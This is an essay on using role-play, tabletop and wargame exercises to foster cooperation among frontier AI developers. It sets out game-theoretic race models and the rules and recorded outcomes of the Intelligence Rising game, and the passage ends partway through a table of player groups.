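# Games and simulations as a way to cooperation among AI developers

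## What these exercises are and what they are meant to change

In role-play exercises about artificial intelligence, players act as the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or as the governments around those companies. They choose how fast to push development, how much effort to spend on safety, what to keep secret and what to promise one another. A facilitator runs the exercise and works out what their choices lead to. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge were trying out an early version in 2017, and research institutes and local volunteer groups now run several such exercises. Most organisers want to teach. Some also hope that people who have played through an AI race together will find it easier to agree on limits and keep to them.

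A developer (a company or laboratory that builds frontier AI systems) gains customers, money and staff by being ahead, and every month it spends on safety testing is a month in which a rival may overtake it. If all developers reason this way, they may all release systems that nobody has tested enough. If those systems are as dangerous as some researchers fear, the developer that wins the race will be harmed along with everyone else. Each developer might prefer that all of them slow down together. But one that slows down alone gives up its place in the race and changes little, and a promise from its rivals to slow down too will reassure it only as far as it trusts them to keep it.

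Game theorists have two models for this kind of problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so trust alone is not enough to secure cooperation. In an assurance game, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will, so changing what each side expects of the other could be enough. Which model fits depends partly on how much danger the competitors believe they share. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between states and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

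Even parties that want to cooperate face the risk of broken promises. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, which draws on years of running a role-play game called Intelligence Rising. In their hypothetical, China promises that if it builds the most powerful AI first, it will still let Western states build their own, but it could go back on its word once it has won. They argue that the parties would need very robust technical and institutional safeguards, and would have to inspect one another's most sensitive work to check that those safeguards were in place.

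### Kinds of exercise

In a role-play exercise, players take the parts of real or invented actors and decide as those actors would. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) adds that people enact the situation realistically "so as to predict a possible future". This definition is narrower than common usage, since many organisers have no interest in prediction.

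A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which players respond to an unfolding scenario, with or without assigned roles. The format is common in emergency planning. The California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness* describes it as key personnel talking through a simulated event in an informal setting, and a hospital manager can take part as a hospital manager. The State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* adds that players' decisions affect how the scenario continues. A tabletop exercise needs no opponents. RAND, an American research institute, runs the Day After AGI series on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work). In that series, all the players sit on one US government committee and advise on a crisis.

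Modern wargaming dates from Prussia in the 1820s. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame by its players' decisions, which both shape events and respond to them. Wargames need opponents, and the handbook treats this adversarial element as perhaps their key characteristic. Armies, businesses and humanitarian organisations all use wargames, and the opponent may be a competitor or a partner whose interests only partly coincide with the player's own.

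In a negotiation simulation, players try to reach an agreement. The University of Utah's *Using serious games to help communities make progress on serious problems* describes participants meeting face to face, each with an assigned role, to make a mock group decision in an invented but realistic scenario. In Digital Promise's description, groups of six to eight have 60 to 90 minutes to agree, and organisers often give people roles very unlike their real ones so that they see the problem as their adversaries do.

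The labels overlap in practice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise, but its use of rival teams comes from wargaming, and its players role-play throughout.

In a role-play, players can make an offer in character and see what follows in the scenario without conceding anything. In an ordinary meeting between competitors, participants speak for their employers, and the other side may hold any offer against them later. Role-plays also differ from citizens' assemblies, where organisers draw members by lot, experts brief them, and the members recommend what they themselves think is right. Nobody in an assembly plays a rival or can gain by deceiving another member.

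Problem-solving workshops, which the social psychologist Herbert Kelman used for decades in the Middle East, are more similar to the AI exercises. Kelman's *Interactive Problem Solving* (1998) describes politically influential members of the conflicting parties meeting in private, as themselves, to explore each other's perspective and look for solutions. He states that the workshops are neither negotiations nor simulations of them. Like the AI exercises, they aim to change what happens outside the sessions, which is the hardest of the exercises' aims.

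### A session from briefing to debrief

Sessions differ a good deal, but most AI role-plays follow roughly the same order.

Players first read a briefing on the organisation they will represent and the state of the world when play begins. In negotiation simulations, everyone gets the same general instructions, and each role also gets confidential ones. One exercise by the AI Futures Project opens in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised this exercise as its *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*.

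Each player or team takes the role of one actor and tries to bring about the world that actor wants, within realistic limits. To keep play from becoming too cautious, Avin and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor has only a 10 per cent chance of doing.

During private planning, each team agrees internally on its aims for the turn, for example how many of its researchers should work on safety and how many on new capabilities.

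**Negotiation.** Teams then talk to each other, openly or in corners. They trade data, money and staff, threaten, and make promises.

**Simultaneous moves.** Each team commits to its actions before it learns what the others have chosen. This tests whether teams keep the agreements they have made. For example, two companies that have just agreed to delay a release by a year each write down a move, and either can write "release". Many games also allow secret moves, so a team can break its word without the others finding out at once.

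The facilitator decides the results of the players' moves, using judgement, written rules, dice or some mixture, and describes the new state of the world before the next turn begins. Avin and colleagues' early games had four to eight turns, each representing a year or two.

The exercise ends with a debrief, in which players drop their roles and the facilitator reveals whatever was secret. The players assess how well their actor did, what surprised them, and which rulings they think were wrong. Avin and colleagues consider this phase crucial, partly because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

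When cooperation succeeds or collapses in a game, the result comes partly from the players and partly from the facilitator's beliefs about how the world works. A facilitator who believes that secret projects nearly always leak will rule that cheating fails, which makes agreements look sturdy, while one who believes the opposite will let the same moves succeed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their facilitators ruled differently on large matters, including the nationalisation of a company and the safety of an advanced AI system. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can become a "dominant player" and advises them to use as light a touch as possible.

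### Three uses

People who recommend these exercises often treat three different claims as one: that the exercises teach the players something, that they help predict what real actors would do, and that they help real competitors reach agreement. An exercise's success at one of these is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

Teaching is the most common aim. In *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists three functions for the game: to make very advanced AI and its risks feel more plausible, to pass on lessons from AI governance research, and to study how players think about such situations. The list does not include brokering agreement between developers, although CSER reports sessions at leading AI laboratories. Role-play may not teach especially well. Druckman and Ebner reviewed dozens of studies of simulations in a 2013 article and, according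 to the Resolution Systems Institute, found that simulations motivate students but convey concepts no better than conventional teaching.

The case for prediction rests on work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, cited by Avin and colleagues, on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices alike forecast badly when the researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had decided. The UK Ministry of Defence nevertheless says that "wargames are not predictive". It says they can show that an outcome is plausible but never that it is probable, and that a single run can easily mislead. I would not call this a contradiction, because the forecasting studies compared play with decisions that real people had made.

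Nobody can yet make that comparison for a race to build transformative AI. Teaching and forecasting also call for different designs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set AI progress in their game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would feel how quickly AI might advance. That choice suits teaching better than forecasting, although they later found the fast schedule surprisingly accurate.

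Lawrence Susskind, a mediator and designer of negotiation games, advocates the third use. In *Can Games Really Change the Course of History?*, he argues that a game can alter a high-stakes negotiation only when the actual negotiators play it beforehand. He doubts that results from students or other stand-ins will mean much to governments. Real negotiators work from scripts their governments have approved, and they have careers to protect. An eloquent player in a weak role can also sway a classroom, but this seldom happens between states.

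Susskind's main example comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which invited the parties most likely to object to a new regulation to draft it together. The night before their first formal session, participants played a game called Dirty Stuff, usually in a role far from their own so that nobody would give away the next day's position. Susskind says that players almost always left the debrief seeing openings for cooperation, and that he often heard them mention the game during the real talks to chide a partner into trying harder. This is testimony from someone who helped make the game, and there was no comparison group of negotiators who had not played it. Still, the example shows how organisers can take the third use seriously, by having the right people play just before a negotiation they have already agreed to hold.

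### From play to a kept commitment

For an exercise to help real competitors cooperate, a whole series of things has to happen:

1. Players change their view of the risk, or of each other.
2. They reach an agreement inside the game.
3. People who hold power carry that agreement, or the idea behind it, out of the room.
4. The real actors adopt it.
5. They keep it when breaking it would pay.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single step in it. To use invented figures, if each step had a 60 per cent chance of following from the one before, about 8 sessions in 100 would end in a kept commitment. That rate might still justify spending an afternoon on a session, but the arithmetic shows why enthusiastic feedback from players is weak evidence that a commitment will be made and kept.

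The chain is also simpler than what happens in practice. Players who fail to agree and watch their simulated world end badly may leave more willing to negotiate than players who found an easy compromise. A change of view can also work against cooperation, as when someone whose partner cheated on the last turn concludes that real rivals would do the same.

Practitioners have long worried about how to get what happens in these meetings to affect decisions outside them. Kelman and Cohen, in *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, say that the requirements for producing change in participants may conflict with those for transferring that change to policy. One reason might be that people who can act on a new idea, such as chief executives or ministers, have more reason to guard their words. People far from power can think aloud and revise their opinions, but nobody has to listen to them afterwards. Rouhana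 (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, likewise distinguishes the short-term objectives of such meetings from their long-term impact on a conflict.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the chain. Surveys before and after play can measure changes in participants' views. Records of AI games show whether players reach agreements and whether those agreements last until the final turn. Case reports from exercises with officials, negotiators and company staff can show whether ideas from an exercise are adopted outside it. Laboratory experiments can test on a small scale whether people who have talked or made pledges then keep their word, and game theory can identify when keeping it would be in their interest. Simulations with language models as players have no human participants whose views could change, so they bear on the chain indirectly.

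### Who the competing actors are

The companies are the most important competitors because they train the systems and decide when to release them. Some exercises also account for differing views within a company. For example, the AI Futures Project's game has separate roles for a developer's leadership and its safety team, whose advice the leadership may ignore.

Governments affect what companies can promise each other. A government can require safety tests of every developer at once, which removes the fear of being the only one to slow down. It can also press a company to go faster for military reasons, take it over, or use competition law to restrict what rivals may agree on. A pledge between two American developers may be of little use to either if both expect a Chinese developer to carry on with its government's support. Intelligence Rising therefore has players represent both governments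 and companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session with four teams, representing governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

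## Theory: when talk and rehearsal can change the outcome of a race

Trust alone cannot secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be enough in an assurance game.

### Two developers, four outcomes

Two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or fast. Being careful means finishing the safety work before release, and being fast means skipping most of it. Each cell gives the payoff to the developer in the row, counting everything that developer cares about. The numbers are invented for illustration.

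| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 4 | 0 |
| Fast developer | 5 in version one, 3 in version two | 2 |

In both versions, each developer gets a payoff of 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race, so both would rather be careful together. The versions differ only in what a developer gets by racing while its rival is careful.

In version one, if the rival is careful, a developer gets 5 by rushing and 4 by being careful. If the rival rushes, it gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is better either way, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, a developer gets 4p on average by being careful and 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, by rushing. Being careful is better only if 4p > 3p + 2, which would require a probability above 2, so even a developer that fully trusts its rival does better by rushing.

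In version two, a developer that puts the chance of a careful rival at p expects to earn 4p from taking care and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from rushing. Care is better when p is more than 2/3, so a developer should rush if it puts p at 60 per cent but take care at 70 per cent. This is an assurance game, in which mutual care is stable but so is a mutual race, because a developer that expects its rival to rush gets 2 by rushing and 0 by taking care.

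The heads of two leading developers have described their position in a way that fits version two. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange between them at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal to slow down together would be very hard to get.

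Statements like these are weak evidence about the real payoffs. In both versions, a developer that intends to rush does better if its rival is careful, so it has a reason to promise care falsely. If a developer believes its rival's promise of care, it prefers to keep its own promise in version two (4 against 3) and to break it in version one (5 against 4). Talk can therefore help two developers that are already in an assurance game, but they cannot tell from the promises alone whether they are in one.

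### What an exercise could change

An exercise could change the players' view of the prize for rushing by convincing them that a rushed system could easily ruin its maker too. If a disaster is worth 0 and has a 40 per cent chance of happening, the average prize falls from 5 to 3, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The 2 for a mutual race would shrink as well, which strengthens the case for care. This would be the most valuable change, because without it no amount of trust is enough. It also calls for the most suspicion, because the facilitator of a role-play decides how often rushed systems fail, and players may simply adopt the facilitator's estimate.

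An exercise could also change what the developers expect of each other. In version two, a session that raised a developer's confidence in its rival from 60 to 75 per cent would reverse its best choice. A rise from 20 to 50 per cent would not change that choice, though it might look more impressive in a survey.

Finally, players could use the session to design a penalty. Suppose the payoff for rushing against a careful rival is 5 again, both developers have signed a commitment to be careful, and breaking it always lowers a developer's payoff by 2. Rushing then yields 3 against a careful rival and 0 against a fast one, or 3p on average, while care still yields 4p. Care is better whenever p is above 0, so the developers hardly need to trust each other.

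The threshold depends heavily on the details of the penalty and on how reliably violations are detected. If the penalty lapses whenever the rival has also broken its word, the payoff from rushing against a fast rival returns to 2, and the threshold returns to 2/3. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations, care is better once p is above 20 per cent. If they catch 75 per cent, p has to be above 50 per cent, and if they catch only half, no level of trust is enough. Negotiators could usefully argue over such clauses in a rehearsal, where a badly drafted one does no harm.

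Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a broader list of conditions. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They offer no numerical model, but their five factors fit the table closely:

- High trust is a high p.
- Shared upside is a large payoff for mutual care, the 4.
- Low exposure means that a careful developer loses little if its rival rushes, so the 0 is higher.
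- Low advantage means a small prize for rushing alone, as in version two.
- Shared downside means that a mutual race is bad for both, so the 2 is lower.

Starting from version two, a one-point improvement in any of the four payoffs lowers the required trust from 2/3 to 1/2. An exercise can affect trust and what players believe about the payoffs, but changing the payoffs themselves takes other tools. Drug companies also gain by getting to market quickly. Askell and her co-authors think the most plausible reason these companies do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failure.

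Two of their cautions apply to writing a role-play. They assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, but they do not find this plausible and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Instructing a player to win by any means could have the same effect. They also point out that being first is not always an advantage, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market. A game in which the first team to finish takes everything therefore assumes a larger reward for being first than developers may actually face.

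### How much danger cooperation needs

The table takes the payoffs as given. A second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), derives them from the danger of the technology. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk does not fall as that firm moves further above it. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

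In this model, firms are pacing when they hold their development to the speed at which safety improves. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting joint pacing is not. When the danger is high, the reverse is true. At levels in between, both are equilibria. In one example, joint pacing is worth 0.40 on the model's scale and joint racing about 0.34, so both firms would prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing on. Faster safety progress widens the range of danger levels at which pacing can hold.

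An exercise can help most when the danger is moderate, because the firms' expectations then determine which of two stable outcomes occurs. When the danger is low, an exercise cannot change the outcome, because the firms do better by racing. Racing may not be better for outsiders, since the firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

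The same three ranges appear in the game used for a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Its analysis covers two players who must each always play safe or always play unsafe. When the maximum disaster risk is below about 52 per cent, only mutual unsafe play is stable. Between about 52 and 92 per cent, mutual safe play and mutual unsafe play are both stable, and above about 92 per cent only mutual safe play is. These thresholds depend on the game's prizes and costs, so they don't show how dangerous real AI would have to be for mutual safe play to be stable.

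*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work) would be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition. In the model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built, which would harm both states. The model measures that harm relative to the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1.

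When two evenly matched states compete in a winner-take-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the harm from losing control is below about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The authors call the range between these limits the world of Trust, where each state will pause if it expects the other to. They say that diplomatic trust and the signalling of intentions decide the outcome there, which makes it the natural place for an exercise. More uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier. Doubling the uncertainty on their scale lowers the limits to about 0.8 and 2.2.

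The result is different when one state is well ahead. If its lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest, the leader would pause on its own once the cost passes about 1.4. The laggard would keep racing until the cost reached about 3.6, even if it knew for certain that the leader had paused. Between those two costs, reassuring the laggard achieves nothing, because the leader's restraint is what gives the laggard a chance to win. Many role-plays give teams unequal starting positions, so their organisers should not expect trust to work equally well on leaders and laggards.

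All these thresholds depend on the 15 per cent figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys. With 5 per cent instead, the lower limit for evenly matched states rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. The researchers also stress that states act on the cost they perceive. They argue that this perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. However, most of these date from 2023 and 2024, and public alarm is a poor measure of what a government would give up. The researchers concede that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium. If perceived cost matters, an exercise that changed how officials judge a loss of control could in principle move a pair of states from a race into the world of Trust.

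### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

The best-known model of an AI race gives a reason to doubt many organisers' assumption that rivals who understand each other better will be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

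The authors then compare three states of knowledge. For two teams, when giving up all safety is worth as much as the widest possible gap in capability, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, and almost none if a rival is just behind. A team that knows nothing has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average. Which of the other two columns is safer depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, full openness is safer than private knowledge.

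A meeting where staff of competing companies learn how close the race is could therefore do harm, even if everyone leaves on good terms. But lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, and Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering it by building trust and agreeing on common aims. They also acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make trust harder to build. An exercise about invented companies avoids some of this conflict, because players can learn how the others think without learning what they have built.

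More teams usually make the race more dangerous in this model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Two developers who come to trust each other in a session still have to worry about developers who did not take part.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, finds that openness can help sustain pacing. At some levels of danger, firms keep to a slower pace because each expects that if it speeds up, its rival will race too. But a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lasting lead before the rival responds. Pacing then holds only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as one way to shorten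 it. Even with a short delay, a mutual race remains an equilibrium.

The two models give different results because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use information only to judge whether cutting corners would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. Together, the models suggest that knowing a rival's progress is useful when it helps enforce an agreement, and possibly harmful when there is no agreement. This is a reason to have players in an exercise agree on inspections before they reveal how far ahead they are.

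*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A gain in trust therefore does not prevent disaster if trust remains low, as in version two of the table. Fudenberg and Koh also find that, at intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

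### Promises with a penalty attached

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study promises directly. Pairs of developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Safe development costs money and is slower, while unsafe developers risk losing everything they have gained. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than reasoning about each other as in the models above.

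If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, the model has three zones, depending on the risk of disaster. Below a risk of about 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and it spreads. Above about 78 per cent, safe development is better for the group and spreads without help. Between those levels, safe development would be better for the group, but unsafe development spreads anyway.

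In the next version of the model, each pair can agree to develop safely before they start. The agreement holds only if both sign, and anyone who signs and then develops unsafely risks a punishment that slows them down. Either the partner imposes the punishment, which also slows the partner somewhat, or an outside institution does. Developers who refuse to sign can do as they like.

When partners can punish each other, the best strategy over much of the middle zone is to sign the agreement, keep it, punish a partner who breaks it, and develop unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign. Developing unsafely against non-signers prevents them from profiting from a rival's caution. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the offender, some developers who sign and cheat survive. Punishment by an outside institution produces similar results. Punishing all unsafe development, whether or not the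 developer signed, also works in the middle zone if the punishment is effective enough, but it suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone, where taking risks benefits the group.

The model assumes that a careful developer loses nothing when its rival has a disaster, and that partners can always detect a violation and respond to it. It also leaves out everyone outside the race, so "better for the group" means better for the developers. Han and colleagues propose damaging an offender's reputation as one possible sanction, and rely on legal contracts to make agreements binding. It is unclear whether a company could slow a competitor down in either way, but a role-play that includes lawyers could explore this. The model also suggests that players should focus on settling who punishes a violation and how signatories will treat a company that stays out, rather than on the wording of a pledge.

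### The case for racing

Critics think the real world matches version one of the table, or is worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this position and then argues against it. Supporters of the position think that artificial general intelligence is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, and that a country's security therefore depends on who that is. They also think rivals are already racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, a country risks everything if it holds back alone and wins everything if it races while its rival holds back. Supporters also argue that a slowdown would delay benefits such as cures for diseases, and would hold back safety research because researchers need advanced systems to study.

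Root's model of the United States and China begins similarly, with mutual cooperation bringing the highest growth but mutual sabotage as the dominant outcome. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse. Repeated play has the opposite effect in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where the threat of future racing sustains pacing. Roussel and colleagues cite a concrete version of the worry from the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that a one-sided moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

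Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises several catastrophic risks for the winner too, including preventive war and loss of control over the AI, and that being first may not bring domination. They therefore think the 5 in the table is too high. They grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and argue that a country can influence its opponent's behavior through deterrence and offers of cooperation.

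The reply is strongest on the payoffs. If losing control is a serious possibility and would harm the winner too, treating the race as a plain prisoner's dilemma leaves out the most important fact. The reply is weaker on how to influence the opponent, because a government that doubts its rival's promises will also doubt promises made after a friendly simulation. Supporters of racing are right that an exercise cannot remove a real incentive to defect. The models that leave room for cooperation only show which outcomes would be stable. None of them includes conversation, so they cannot show that playing through a race together would move people from the bad stable outcome to the good one.

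## Intelligence Rising: the rules and the record of 43 games

In Intelligence Rising, people bargain for hours over a race to advanced AI. Its published record covers 43 games, and no other game about such a race has a better one. The record comes mainly from the memories of three facilitators who also designed the game, and the rules by themselves would tend to produce several of the patterns they report.

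### From free play to fixed rules

Intelligence Rising grew out of a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017. Shahar Avin, a researcher in Cambridge, took part while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute. CSER notes that the exercise "did not end well". Avin developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and by early 2020 they had tested it at more than 30 events, with groups of 3 to 70 people.

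Players at the early events mostly chose their own roles and could try anything they had time for. Avin and colleagues found that the resulting stories varied too much for anyone to pick out patterns.

A five-day design workshop in 2019 produced the first structured version, with eight roles in four teams. Each government team had a president and a defence chief, and each company team had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. During the pandemic the designers moved the game online, simplified the rules for technology and set formal conditions for winning and losing. All 43 games used this online version's core rules, although some groups played around a table once in-person sessions resumed in 2022.

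### The rules

Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet (Google's parent company) or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Most teams have two or three players. The players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe a game of four to six rounds lasting about 30 minutes each. Each round represents two years.

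Every team has four scores: hard power (military strength), soft power (influence over opinion and law), cyber power (the ability to hack and to resist hacking) and budget. Each team also has a stock of AI talent, which represents researchers, data and computing power together.

In each round a team picks two policy actions, at least one of them public. An action can be anything from a new law to a naval blockade. The team must also assign all its AI talent to research projects, which it may keep secret. All teams move at the same time. With only two actions, a team can attend to few things at once. If it uses one to inspect its rivals' laboratories, it cannot use that action to recruit researchers or raise money.

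The facilitator settles uncertain actions by rolling six-sided dice. A 5 or a 6 counts as a success, so one die succeeds a third of the time. If a single success is enough, rolling three dice raises the chance to 70 per cent.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the lowest level, for example, a team that develops a general language model can then build a text-completion product, which adds a point to its budget, or automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power. Many advances also create "concerns", such as disinformation, which teams can use actions to reduce. If they don't, global stability falls. It starts at 7 out of 10, and in an example from Gruetzemacher and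 colleagues, it is down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. It comes in two forms. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of AI tools with no single agent in charge.

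A team that deploys either form must make a final safety roll, with odds that depend on how much safety research the team can draw on. If several teams deploy at the end, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system spoils the outcome for everybody. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a bad outcome would be 20 per cent with one deployment and 49 per cent with three.

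A team can win in two ways:

- One of its four scores stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn.
- It develops AGI or comprehensive AI services safely.

Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0 or if any team develops a transformative system without sufficient safety measures.

An optional rule for treaties lets the facilitator ask each party in secret, after signing, whether it will comply or try to defect. The facilitator also indicates how easy defection would be, which depends on how much effort the parties have put into verification. More effort makes defection harder.

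### How one agreement collapsed

The players and facilitator of one online game published their recollections of it. The players came from a training programme for people interested in AI safety. Over six years of game time, the American team brought China, Alphabet and Tencent into a pact called the Singapore Agreement. Under it, the United States would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. The early agreement had no arbiter and did not bind the companies that no player controlled, which kept advancing in the facilitator's narration.

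The player for China had been secretly building cyber power from the start. The player expected the others to be kind people who wanted a happy ending, and hoped that outmanoeuvring them would teach AI safety researchers to be careful with ruthless partners. When the Americans asked for a revised draft of the agreement at short notice, the player left out a clause that would have banned Chinese hacking and cost China a point of cyber power, and the American player signed without noticing.

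The agreement collapsed a few turns later, in about ten minutes of play. China was close to the cyber score lead it needed to win the game. During the negotiation phase, the American team noticed that Alphabet could prevent a Chinese win by developing autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement prohibited. The Americans privately told Alphabet that they would ignore the violation.

Alphabet's player reasoned that if somebody was going to build transformative AI, it should be the company with the most talent and the most safety research. So Alphabet assigned its talent to human-level decision-making, the last step before AGI, instead of the cyber weapons. The player wanted to do this in secret but did not understand the procedure, so the move was public. The Americans had already used both their actions and could not think of a response in the two minutes or so they had left.

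China then struck Alphabet's headquarters and servers, spending three points of hard power and seven of cyber power, and destroyed most of the company's talent. The American team offered to submit to Chinese leadership, but the dice roll failed. The team then backed Alphabet in a last attempt at AGI, which failed, and the United States launched a nuclear attack. China won anyway. With no serious rival left, it spent years checking its own system before deploying it fully, and the safety roll succeeded.

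The story is a warning about loose drafting and private exceptions, but the game created much of the pressure. The Americans broke their agreement so that China would not win on points, but no real state wins outright by leading on a single measure for two years. China's player had considered only anonymous cyber attacks until the facilitator mentioned in private that the world would condone military force. One American player realised that a Chinese victory would be better than a disaster for everyone, but did not act on this because it would have spoiled a competitive game. The same player later asked for a version that all the teams could win together.

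### How the facilitators compiled their record

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games, alone or together, between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total. They wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games. It appeared in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

After each game, the facilitator was meant to fill in a form, describing the main events of the early, middle, late and end stages and rating how strongly eleven themes had featured, including agreements between states or companies. Facilitators completed forms for 17 games. They also wrote reports for the clients of about a quarter of the games.

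Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recur, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's own views. The three facilitators then worked together on a virtual whiteboard to sort their answers into clusters, name the clusters and discuss what they had in common. They agreed on five main insights and twelve clusters of recurring features.

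Facilitators see the secret moves, so they know about betrayals that most players discover only in the debrief, if at all. They can also recognise strategies that recur across groups. But nobody analysed recordings or counted outcomes. The study gives most frequencies in words such as "few", "often" and "usually", and it reports no totals from the theme ratings, which could have shown how many of the 17 documented games included an agreement. The facilitators had no form to consult for the other 26 games, and the earliest game was four years old when they submitted the study.

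Even an account written soon after a game can miss something important. The facilitator of the Singapore Agreement game wrote a summary within about a week, in which Alphabet breaks the agreement on its own initiative. The summary leaves out the private permission that came first, which both the American player and Alphabet's player describe. A likely reason for such gaps, according to the study, is that facilitators found online games harder to follow because so many video calls and private messages were going on at once.

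Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper, and they say they steered its stories, both openly and unintentionally. They are similar in age, gender and academic background. They also exchanged lessons throughout, so their reports of the same pattern are not independent observations. Clients paid for about half of the games.

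The groups that played were as follows:

| Kind of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and other non-governmental organisations | 7 |
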